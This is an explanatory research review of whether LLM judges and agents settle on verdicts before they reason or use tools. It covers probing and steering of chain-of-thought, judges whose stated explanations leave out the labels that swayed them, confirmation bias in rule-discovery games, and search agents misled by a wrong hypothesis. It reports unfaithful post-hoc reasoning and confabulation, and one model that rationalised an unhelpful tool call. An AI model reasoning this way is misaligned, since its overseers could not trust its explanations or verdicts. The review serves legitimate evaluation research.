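Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's final answer in its activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five small instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, none of which involved judging anyone's work.

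Their instrument, a difference-of-means probe, takes four steps to build and use:

- Let the model reason and answer 500 training questions, then sort the questions by its final answer.
- Average the activations at the colon within each group, giving μ_yes and μ_no.
- Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, w = μ_yes − μ_no.
- For each new question, with activations x at the colon, compute the score cos(x, w). A high score predicts "yes".

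The accuracy measure, AUC, is the chance that the probe scores a random question the model will answer "yes" higher than a random one it will answer "no". Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The averages below are calculated from the five models' results.

| Question | Average AUC | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1 point |
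| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.996 | none |
| Is the statement about sport plausible? | 0.91 | 9 points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the puzzle? | 0.75 | 10 points |

The probe seems to track the model's answer rather than just the correct one. Qwen 2.5 3B got only 79 per cent of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.996. Cox and colleagues argue that an answer is harder to predict in advance when the model needs its reasoning to find it. The logic puzzles fit that explanation, but reasoning helped almost as much on the sport questions, where the probe still did well.

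A model can still change an answer it formed early. When the experimenters replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20 per cent of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed between 52 and 78 per cent of their answers about anachronisms. A judge might likewise abandon an early verdict if a tool returned strong evidence against it, provided the judge ran a test that could produce such evidence.

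### Steering the model to a wrong answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w affects the answer or only predicts it. On questions the model had answered correctly, they added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote after the prompt, to push the model towards the wrong answer. The answer often flipped, and it flipped more often than when they added an equally large vector in a random direction perpendicular to w.

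Cox and colleagues report two main ways the written reasoning went wrong. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then accepted an implausible sentence about him. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. This resembles over-trust in tool-using judges, where the verdict contradicts the evidence.

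In a random sample of 200 steered answers that Cox and colleagues used to check their classifier, the classifier labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. The combination became more frequent as the steering grew stronger, so some of the bad reasoning probably reflects damage to the model rather than skilful advocacy.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have biased the choice of "yes" or "no" directly, without changing any earlier commitment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They could have separated the two effects by switching the steering off just before the answer.

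### Reasoning models and harder questions

Most of the strongest judges are now reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate at length. Results for these models are mixed. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe did well only on anachronisms, and steering flipped few answers on any task.

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with a probe that combines activations from across the text. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the final answer from early in the reasoning, well before another model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose gradually, and DeepSeek-R1's text revealed the answer at about the same rate. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose whether to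 act or abstain, provides a clearer counterexample to the idea that verdicts form early. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe did little better than a prediction from the text alone. Its AUC then jumped from 0.68 to 0.976 at the end.

Verdict-first reasoning therefore seems most likely where an answer comes easily, whether or not it is right. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, even though the car has to be there, and a long reasoning budget hardly helped. Jo also used a second model to interpret the activations just before the answer. Its output was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six that ended with "drive". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that reasoning can sometimes overturn a wrong first impression.

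When a judge needs a tool to learn the deciding fact, such as whether 200 rows reached a database, any verdict it reaches before using the tool is a guess, even if the verdict comes easily.

### Judges that don't mention what moved them

Most evidence about judges themselves comes from their behaviour. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, attached a label to each text, and then swapped the labels.

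GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when it was labelled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and 42 per cent of the time when the dates were swapped. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source produced a difference of 18 points. Some of the other differences were only 3 to 7 points, too small to rely on with 100 pairs. No explanation from either model gave any of the labels as a reason. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

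This result is less surprising given that the prompt required the chosen response first and the reason second. The visible reason could not have produced the verdict, although Gemini may have reasoned privately beforehand. The experiment shows that a developer can't use these explanations to detect a label's influence, but it leaves open when the judge reached its verdict and whether reasons written first would have more accurately reflected the basis for it.

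### False labels on summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) examined both the judges' verdicts and their explanations. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won consistently. One human annotator called 94 of 100 sampled pairs a tie, and another called 92 a tie.

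The judges saw the summaries without labels, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older extraction program, with those labels swapped, or with meaningless badges. In a further condition, they saw swapped labels and then learned the "true" ones. Three measures track the effect:

- Outcome anchoring is the share of all movement in the verdicts that goes towards the option the label favours.
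- Label-aligned explanation covers cases where the verdict stayed the same. It is the share of explanations whose wording is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other one.
- Explanation drift measures how far the wording moved from the explanation given without labels, again with the verdict unchanged.

Tapwal and colleagues compared a plain judge, a judge told to consider four criteria, and their own procedure, called proof before preference. The table pools their counts for the five judges. Each cell gives the percentages of verdicts for summary 1, summary 2 and a tie.

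| Labels | Plain judge | Four criteria | Proof before preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 / 49 / 0 | 14 / 9 / 76 | 5 / 5 / 89 |
| "True" | 92 / 8 / 0 | 79 / 7 / 14 | 6 / 5 / 89 |
| Swapped | 86 / 14 / 0 | 78 / 8 / 14 | 6 / 6 / 89 |
| Meaningless badges | 76 / 24 / 0 | 58 / 26 / 16 | 6 / 6 / 89 |

Labels clearly affected the first two kinds of judge, but it is much less clear that these judges preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label. If they had, swapping the labels should have reversed their preference, but it hardly changed. Tapwal and colleagues describe the plain judge's response to swapped labels as negligible anchoring in their main text and as strong anchoring in an appendix. The appendix is also inconsistent about which summary the swapped labels favoured.

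The explanation measures are weaker still. Label alignment reached about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. A score below 0.5 means that most explanations were closer to the description of the other label, so these scores should be compared with those for explanations written without labels, but Tapwal and colleagues don't give that comparison. They report drift of 0.75 to 0.81, which on the drift scale would make the two explanations nearly opposite in meaning. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure they also define. Either way, a change in wording doesn't show that the label caused the verdict.

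### Proof before preference

The procedure makes the judge commit to its evidence before it expresses a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or point to the passage that supports it, and the judge may not give a score or verdict.
2. The evaluator locks the notes, so the judge can't revise them later to suit a preference.
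3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
4. The scores, with equal weights by default, determine the ranking, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

With this procedure, labels made almost no difference to the verdicts. After receiving the "true" labels, the judges revised 5 to 22 per cent of their verdicts, compared with 76 to 85 per cent for the plain judge. Padding one summary with redundant text moved at most 2 per cent of verdicts towards that summary, compared with 4 to 11 per cent for the plain judge and 9 to 14 per cent for the judge with four criteria.

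Proof before preference and the four-criteria judge consider the same qualities, which makes the comparison useful. The four-criteria prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, like the prompt in *The Silent Judge*, while proof before preference puts the evidence first. But proof before preference also requires quotations and separate scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from the order.

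Most of the stability comes from ties. A judge that always answered "tie" would be unaffected by labels but useless for choosing between summaries. When the procedure did pick a winner under the "true" labels, it chose summary 1 in 290 cases and summary 2 in 273, so the labels weren't driving those choices either. But Tapwal and colleagues don't report whether the procedure still identifies the better summary when there is one.

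They acknowledge that they tested only summaries, reported no confidence intervals, and did not measure variation between repeated runs or the extra cost. They also warn that their explanation measures depend on the scoring method. Another weakness is that the prompt for the first step still shows the labels. Locking the notes prevents the judge from rewriting them later, but a judge that already favours one summary can still choose quotations that support it. A tool-using judge could similarly choose tests that its favoured answer would easily pass, and those tests would then be locked in.

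### Does the verdict also come before the tool call?

These experiments make it plausible that a judge decides first and then runs tests to support its decision, but they don't demonstrate it, because none of them gave the model a tool. A tool can return a result the judge didn't expect, whereas the model writes all of its own reasoning.

No 2026 study appears to have tracked a tool-using judge's verdict before each call. The closest, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), probed two reasoning models for their decision on whether to call a tool. Before any reasoning, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and its prediction matched the one it made at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time. Steering flipped between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. In one case, a model had no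 way to play a song, so it set the volume to 100 and argued that this was what the user wanted.

That shows a model can rationalise a tool call, but deciding to use a tool is different from reaching a verdict on someone's work. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) read activations before every step of a longer task, which is the right time to look for an early verdict, but their probes estimate whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is.

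A direct experiment could use pairs of runs in which the agent's report is identical but the database is complete in one and incomplete in the other, so that the judge could tell them apart only by using a tool. Before each tool call, the experimenter would estimate the judge's current verdict with a probe, then record how well the chosen test could distinguish a complete database from an incomplete one. If the early verdict predicted the final one regardless of what the database contained, the tool results would be having little effect. If judges with firmer early verdicts also chose weaker tests, that would suggest confirmation bias in the choice of test. However, an easy case could produce both a firm verdict and a weak test, so the experimenter would still have to steer the verdict and see whether the next test changed.

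Developers can't read the activations of most commercial models, but they can ask a model for its current assessment. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) does this by copying an agent's history at each decision point, asking the copy, and discarding the reply so that the original run continues undisturbed. An experimenter could ask a judge for its verdict in the same way. Measuring the judge's confidence when it writes its verdict would be too late. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) took that measurement with judges that reason first and found that the verdict only repeated a decision already present in the text.

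Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on 50 judges that had no tools, using a benchmark where the more polished answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 46 per cent of the time, while the probes reached 85 per cent, or 69 per cent with surface features such as length removed. The activations contained information about the better answer that the verdicts didn't reflect. A probe trained on correct verdicts could therefore find the right answer in a judge that is about to give the wrong one, so the experiment's probe should be trained on the verdicts the judge actually gives.

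## Which tests models choose in rule-discovery games

An early verdict does the most harm when the judge then picks only tests that cannot contradict it. Researchers have studied this kind of choice most closely in rule-discovery games, where a player tries to work out a hidden rule by proposing examples and being told whether each one fits. The players in the experiments below are language models solving puzzles, not judging work, so any lesson for judges is an inference. But experimenters know the true rule and see the player's leading hypothesis as the game proceeds, so they can tell whether a given test could have exposed a mistake.

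### Wason's number task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The rule, which the students had to discover, was "any three numbers in increasing order". They wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. They announced a rule once they felt highly confident, and if it was wrong they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

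Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and then 1, 3, 5. After four answers of "yes", the student announced that each number was two more than the last. The student then announced three more wrong rules, all variations on equal spacing, before trying 1, 4, 9 and finding the correct one.

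The six successful students proposed an average of 1.79 triples that broke their current idea for each one that fitted it. The 22 who went wrong averaged 0.24, and they stopped sooner, after fewer than four triples on average, compared with eight for the successful students. In 18 of the 22 cases, the reason a student gave for the first triple reappeared in the rule they announced.

Wason points out that only a "yes" to a triple that breaks a guessed rule like "increasing by 2" can eliminate it. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 doesn't eliminate the rule, because "increasing by 2" also predicts a "no" for that triple.

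### When a confirming test can refute a hypothesis

Wason's students mostly ran confirming tests, and psychologists often cited this as a failure of reasoning. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the habit is often sensible but fails in Wason's task because the students' guesses tended to be narrower than the true rule. A confirming test can refute a hypothesis that is too broad, but never one that is too narrow.

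The table illustrates the five possible relations for a player whose hypothesis is "increasing by 2". Most of the examples are from Klayman and Ha.

| True rule | The hypothesis is | Confirming test that refutes it | Disconfirming test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | none exists | 2, 4, 7 (answer: yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 (answer: no) | none exists |
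| Three even numbers | partly right | 1, 3, 5 (answer: no) | 4, 6, 2 (answer: yes) |
| Decreasing numbers | entirely wrong | 6, 8, 10 (answer: no) | 9, 5, 1 (answer: yes) |
| Increasing by 2 | correct | none exists | none exists |

Most players of Wason's task are in the first row. The fourth row can't occur in this task, because 2, 4, 6 fits the true rule and would also fit the player's guess. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know which row applies to them.

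Klayman and Ha therefore separate two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation". A person can test cases that should fail if the hypothesis is right, or test the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. In Wason's task these two strategies are the same, but in the second row they are opposites.

They also work out which kind of test is the better bet for someone who doesn't know how the hypothesis and the rule relate. Let t be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and suppose the hypothesis covers about the same share. Let z⁺ be the chance that a confirming test refutes the hypothesis and z⁻ the chance that a disconfirming test does. Then

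z⁺ ≈ z⁻ × (1 − t) ÷ t

If 100 of 1,000 cases fit the rule, 100 fit the hypothesis, and 80 fit both, the hypothesis wrongly includes 20 cases and wrongly leaves out 20. A confirming test, drawn from the 100 cases the hypothesis covers, finds a mistake 20 per cent of the time, while a disconfirming test, drawn from the other 900, finds one about 2 per cent of the time. Confirming tests are the better choice whenever the rule covers less than half of all cases.

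The formula assumes that the hypothesis covers about as many triples as the true rule. The rule "increasing" covers about a sixth of all triples, and the hypothesis "increasing by 2" covers a tiny fraction of those, which is why the students' strategy failed.

### Language models on number rules

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wason's task for language models. The model is given a triple that fits a hidden rule and guesses the rule. It then proposes a new triple, is told whether it fits, and guesses again, repeating this for 45 turns. It gets no feedback on its guesses. An episode counts as a success if any guess was right, which is lenient because the model never has to commit to one answer.

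The test set has 16 rules in four groups, such as "all odd", "descending" and "at least one multiple of 3". Each starting triple fits all four rules in its group, so the triple alone doesn't show which rule is correct. Each group has five starting triples, and pairing each triple with each of the group's four rules gives 80 episodes. To classify the tests, one language model turned each guess into a short Python function that checked whether the next triple fitted the guess. A second model decided whether guesses were correct. Human judgements matched at least 98.5 per cent of the 200 decisions checked of each kind.

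Jhaveri and colleagues count eleven models, but they ran three Qwen3 models twice, with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. With the ordinary prompt, all eleven configurations ran more confirming tests than disconfirming ones. The ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14, or one disconfirming test in every eight, to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o solved 11 per cent of its episodes, and its first guess was already right in every episode it solved, so its 45 tests per episode did not help it solve any more.

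Across models and prompts, a higher ratio went with higher success. But the paper's own example of the bias shows that the ratio doesn't always capture why a model fails. Given 12, −36, −36, a model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal, when the rule is "all even". It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. This is the third row of the table above, where a test that fits the guess can still refute it. The model's mistake was to test only even numbers, since 3, 5, 5 also fits the guess and would have refuted it.

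Jhaveri and colleagues justify keeping Wason's measure by saying that their hidden rules are generally broad, but some are narrow. Within the range they used, "at least one odd" covers seven in eight triples, while "all cube numbers" covers fewer than one in 10,000. A guess can easily be broader than the cube rule, and then only a confirming test, meaning a triple that fits the guess, can refute it.

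### Two falsification prompts

Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two remedies from research on people. One, Think-in-Opposites, adapts a training exercise from *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023). The model is instructed to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test it. If the new triple still fits the rule, the feature probably doesn't matter. For example, a model that has noticed two equal numbers in 12, −36, −36 would try a triple with no equal numbers, such as 2, 4, 6.

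Dual-Goal asks the model for two rules instead of one. The first describes the triples that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and the second describes all other triples, called MED. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". In *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (Ball and Gale, 2006), the success rate for people was about 20 per cent on the standard task and over 60 per cent on this version. The prompt never tells the player to look for contrary evidence, so it is a falsification prompt only in a loose sense. Klayman and Ha note that people in an early version of the experiment ran even fewer disconfirming tests than usual. These players treated MED as a second hypothesis and ran confirming tests on it as well, which led them to try triples that didn't fit their first hypothesis.

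Each cell below gives the result for the ordinary prompt, then Think-in-Opposites, then Dual-Goal.

| Model | Success (%) | Disconfirming tests per confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| **With thinking** | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 / 36 / 40 | 0.15 / 0.35 / 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 / 48 / 58 | 0.19 / 0.26 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 / 61 / 60 | 0.14 / 0.54 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35 / 46 / 50 | 0.32 / 0.48 / 0.61 |
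| QwQ-32B | 50 / 59 / 58 | 0.36 / 0.37 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 / 78 / 78 | 0.66 / 0.75 / 0.77 |
| **Without thinking** | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 / 6 / 8 | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 / 29 / 13 | 0.72 / 0.90 / 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 / 36 / 10 | 0.50 / 0.63 / 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 / 38 / 20 | 0.37 / 0.50 / 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 11 / 16 / 14 | 0.25 / 0.17 / 0.34 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that two prompts, Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal, raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent. Those figures match the average over both prompts for the six configurations with thinking. Across all eleven configurations, success rose from about 32 to 39 per cent. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 percentage points, while Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6. Qwen3-32B had the largest drop, from 33 to 10 per cent.

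The most likely reason for the difference is that models without thinking had no room to work through the instruction. They wrote between 6 and 24 tokens per turn, enough for a triple or a short rule, while most of the thinking models wrote more than 1,000. Dual-Goal also made the models without thinking state two rules at once. Part of Qwen3-32B's decline came before any test, because its first guess was right in 10 per cent of episodes instead of 23 per cent.

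### Teaching the habit by fine-tuning

A developer might prefer a model that tests its ideas properly without a special prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded a model playing 1,600 training games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and kept the 72,000 turns in which it chose a test, along with its reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce those turns when given only the ordinary prompt. In some versions the fine-tuned model learned from its own transcripts, and in others from a larger model's. The rules used in training differed from those used in evaluation.

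The second task in the table, the Blicket test, comes from research on how children learn about causes. Some objects in a set are "blickets", which can switch on a machine. A hidden rule determines whether this takes at least one blicket, exactly one, or all of them. The model chooses which objects to place on the machine and has to name both the blickets and the rule.

| Model, with the ordinary prompt | Number rules solved | Blicket puzzles solved |
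|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 21% | 32% |
| Trained on its own Think-in-Opposites games | 35% | 34% |
| Trained on the 32B model's ordinary games | 44% | 36% |
| Trained on the 32B model's Think-in-Opposites games | 59% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, no fine-tuning | 41% | 57% |
| Trained on its own Think-in-Opposites games | 64% | 77% |

The habit carried over well to new number rules. The 32-billion-parameter model did about as well after training as it had with the special prompt. The smaller model gained most when it learned from the larger one.

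The training transferred less consistently to the Blicket test. The large model improved by 20 percentage points, but it did better, at 86 per cent, when Jhaveri and colleagues gave it a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the task instead of training it. The small model's gains could all have been due to chance.

The pattern reversed for mathematics. The models attempted competition problems, and after each wrong answer they were told it was wrong and tried again, up to five times. On AIME 2025, a set of American competition problems, the small model's final score rose from 33 to 60 per cent after training on its own number games, and on a harder set it rose from 30 to 40 per cent. The large model's gains, from 73 to 80 per cent and from 52 to 54 per cent, could be due to chance.

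Neither model improved reliably on both new tasks, so it is hard to say that either learned a general habit of doubting its own ideas. The mathematics task also differs from choosing tests, because the model didn't have to discover that it was wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't give the mathematics problems to a model trained on ordinary number games, which would have helped show whether any practice at revising guesses over many turns has the same effect.

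### A game in which confirming tests can't help

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced numbers with categories of things. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and has to find the category the experimenter has in mind. It proposes three items at a time, states its current hypothesis, and can make a final guess at any point within the 20-turn limit. A wrong guess doesn't end the game. Twelve models played 100 games each.

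The experimenters drew the three starting items from a smaller category inside the true one. If the answer is "animal", all three might be vertebrates. Players therefore tend to start with too narrow a guess. This is the case in the first row of the earlier table, where every confirming test comes back "yes" and only a disconfirming test can reveal the error. Bertolazzi and colleagues say that they built the game this way and that disconfirming tests are not always better.

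In this setting, models that ran fewer confirming tests did much better. The correlation between a model's share of confirming tests and its success rate was −0.78. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75 per cent of its games, and 27 per cent of its tests were confirming. Among models without extended reasoning, the share of confirming tests ranged from 66 to 82 per cent, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41 per cent of its games. The smallest models did poorly even with extended reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano won only 12 per cent of its games.

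Bertolazzi and colleagues also analysed the 1,200 games individually, allowing for differences between models, because a correlation across twelve models could mean that stronger models do everything better. The odds of winning a game with only confirming tests were about one sixtieth of the odds for a game with none.

Each model also answered its own queries in a separate conversation, so wrong answers could have misled it during the game. For most models, a human annotator agreed with 85 to 95 per cent of the answers, and models succeeded about as often in games with a detected error as in the others.

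To check how often the design worked as intended, the experimenters had GPT-5-Mini label how each hypothesis related to the true category. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns. GPT-OSS-20B's tests refuted its hypothesis on 59 per cent of turns, compared with 18 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick.

GPT-OSS-20B refuted its own ideas more often than GPT-5.2-Chat did but won fewer games. In lost games, the models often failed to find a better idea after a refutation. They moved to categories that only partly overlapped with the right one, or to rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". At least one rule of this kind appeared in 92 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games. That figure probably overstates the problem, because lost games run to the full 20 turns, which gives the model more chances to propose such a rule.

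### Success without more disconfirming tests

Several results from the number games suggest that success doesn't depend only on running disconfirming tests. Thinking mode raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models by 9 to 15 percentage points, even though their ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell by more than half. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that something else must explain this gain. Perhaps the models thought of better rules or read the feedback more carefully.

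Similarly, fine-tuning the small Qwen3 model on the large one's ordinary games raised its success rate from 21 to 44 per cent, even though the large model ran hardly any disconfirming tests in those games. The small model's own ratio rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, which could be chance.

In a further check, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models a list of 12 candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but success stayed at 79 per cent for one and rose only from 77 to 79 per cent for the other. They suggest that the task was too easy for strategy to matter much. Another reason may be that, when the candidate rules are listed, the best test is one that fits about half of the remaining rules, whether or not it fits the model's favourite.

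The ratio is a flawed measure of what leads to success. Jhaveri and colleagues add up tests across all episodes and stop counting when the model first guesses right, so a failed episode contributes 45 tests and a quick success only a few. A low ratio may therefore partly reflect models that are already stuck and keep trying similar triples. With the ordinary prompt, solved episodes had a higher ratio than failed ones in six of the ten configurations that allow a comparison, and a lower ratio in the other four.

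Research on people suggests that a test's content matters more than its type. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, found that an exercise in thinking in opposites nearly doubled people's success. People who did it didn't test more triples, but they repeated the same hypothesis less and more often noticed that the order of the numbers might matter. The same article describes an earlier experiment with the Dual-Goal task in which players also saw one example of a MED triple, meaning one that breaks the rule. About 75 per cent succeeded when the example was 6, 4, 2, which reverses 2, 4, 6, but only about 20 per cent did when it was 4, 4, 4, which doesn't draw attention to the contrast between ascending and descending order.

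A model can also fail to learn from a good test. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents tried to work out simple equations by changing the variables and watching the result. They often changed several variables at once, so they couldn't tell which one had made the difference. They also tended to settle on an early hypothesis and interpret new results as support for it. Structured guidance helped. Counting disconfirming tests would not detect the second fault, because it concerns how the agents interpret evidence.

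### When judging resembles the game

Unlike Wason's students, a judge who believes "this program is correct" can't hold a claim that is too narrow, because the claim covers every valid input. If the claim is wrong, it is too broad, and the test that refutes it is a confirming one. The judge tries an input on which it expects the program to succeed, and the program fails. As with the routine and edge-case tests described earlier, the claim predicts a pass every time, so the ratio that Jhaveri and colleagues measure would be zero however demanding the tests were.

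This judge needs to pick tests with high diagnostic value. The chance that a random valid input exposes a fault equals the share of valid inputs the program gets wrong. If that share is one in 1,000, even 1,000 random tests would miss the fault more than a third of the time, so the judge has to think about where a fault is likely to be. The same applies to the case of the 12 invented employees, where the judge believed that the agent's analysis was complete. Counting the agent's own table and counting the real salary table were both confirming tests, since a complete analysis would match either one, but only the second could have proved the judge wrong.

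Wason's trap applies more closely when a judge has to say what is wrong with a piece of work, or how far a fault extends. Suppose a judge decides that a sorting program fails on empty lists, when it actually fails on any list with fewer than two items. Every test with an empty list will produce the failure the judge expects. To find the real extent of the fault, the judge has to try a list with one item, where its explanation predicts that the program will work. The narrow explanation may be good enough for a judge that only returns pass or fail, but not for one that writes critiques for a developer or grades how serious a fault is.

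Think-in-Opposites might help in both situations, though none of these experiments tried it on a judge. It involves changing one feature of the last example, which for a program could mean following a sorted list with an unsorted one, or a positive number with a negative one. This would push a judge towards more varied inputs even where every test is a confirming test. The results for models without thinking suggest that the judge should be able to reason before it chooses each test, and that a developer should check whether the prompt has made its verdicts worse.

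## Search agents given a wrong hypothesis

A judge that searches sees only the documents its queries return and reads in full only those it opens, whereas a player in a rule-discovery game gets an answer to every example it proposes. Xiao and Yu gave search agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched and traced which evidence they retrieved, which they opened and what they finally answered. The agents were answering questions, not judging work, so applying the results to judges is an inference, but a judge that checks a claimed answer by searching starts from a similar position.

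### One question in four versions

The experiment uses small invented worlds. A program fills sentence templates with fictional names, dates and relationships to produce a question, its correct answer and 19 to 29 short documents. No model can know the answer from training, and the experimenters know which candidate each document supports. The agent has two tools. One searches the documents by keyword and returns up to three titles with snippets, and the other opens a document in full. In this experiment, the agent can make up to eight tool calls before it has to answer.

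One world concerns who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, an invented work. Three documents, written as first-hand records from the time, support the correct answer, Dagny Vantiel. Three later records credit Maren Corvane. Because the count is tied, an agent that reads both sets has to notice that the first-hand records are better evidence.

| Version | What follows "Who was the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables?" |
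|---|---|
| No hypothesis | Nothing |
| Wrong hypothesis | "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" |
| Correct hypothesis | The same sentence with Dagny Vantiel's name |
| Self-generated hypothesis | "Before searching, state your initial hypothesis in one sentence." |

The wording is mild, since the user admits doubt and asks for a check. Xiao and Yu ran ten models on 200 worlds each and had language models from other families grade the answers. They dropped Claude Fable 5 from this comparison because it returned empty responses in 63 of the 200 runs without a hypothesis and 31 of the 200 with the wrong one.

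### Where the error entered

The first three columns of figures show the drop, in percentage points, from the version without a hypothesis to the version with the wrong one. Negative figures are small gains. The last column covers only runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence. It shows the share that still ended on the wrong name, first without the hypothesis and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Counter-evidence retrieved | Counter-evidence opened | Wrong despite opening it |
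|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% / 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% / 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% / 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% / 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% / 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% / 1% |
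| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% / 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong mainly in what they searched for. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship of the series and Luna as the fast, affordable model, so the problem isn't limited to cheap models. Sol opened counter-evidence in 66 of its runs with the wrong hypothesis, and it didn't answer with Corvane or the equivalent wrong name in any of them. Its accuracy fell by almost exactly as much as the rate at which it opened counter-evidence. Sol could evidently tell a good record from a poor one, but it never saw a good one in about two thirds of its runs.

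The share of queries that contained the wrong candidate's name rose from 14 to 79 per cent for Luna and from 15 to 68 per cent for Sol. A keyword tool favours documents that contain the query's words. Three documents support the wrong candidate and a results page has three places, so one query with that name could fill the page. Like the search for Félix Hernández's perfect game, such a query is a confirming test with almost no diagnostic value, because the later records would come up whoever wrote the tables.

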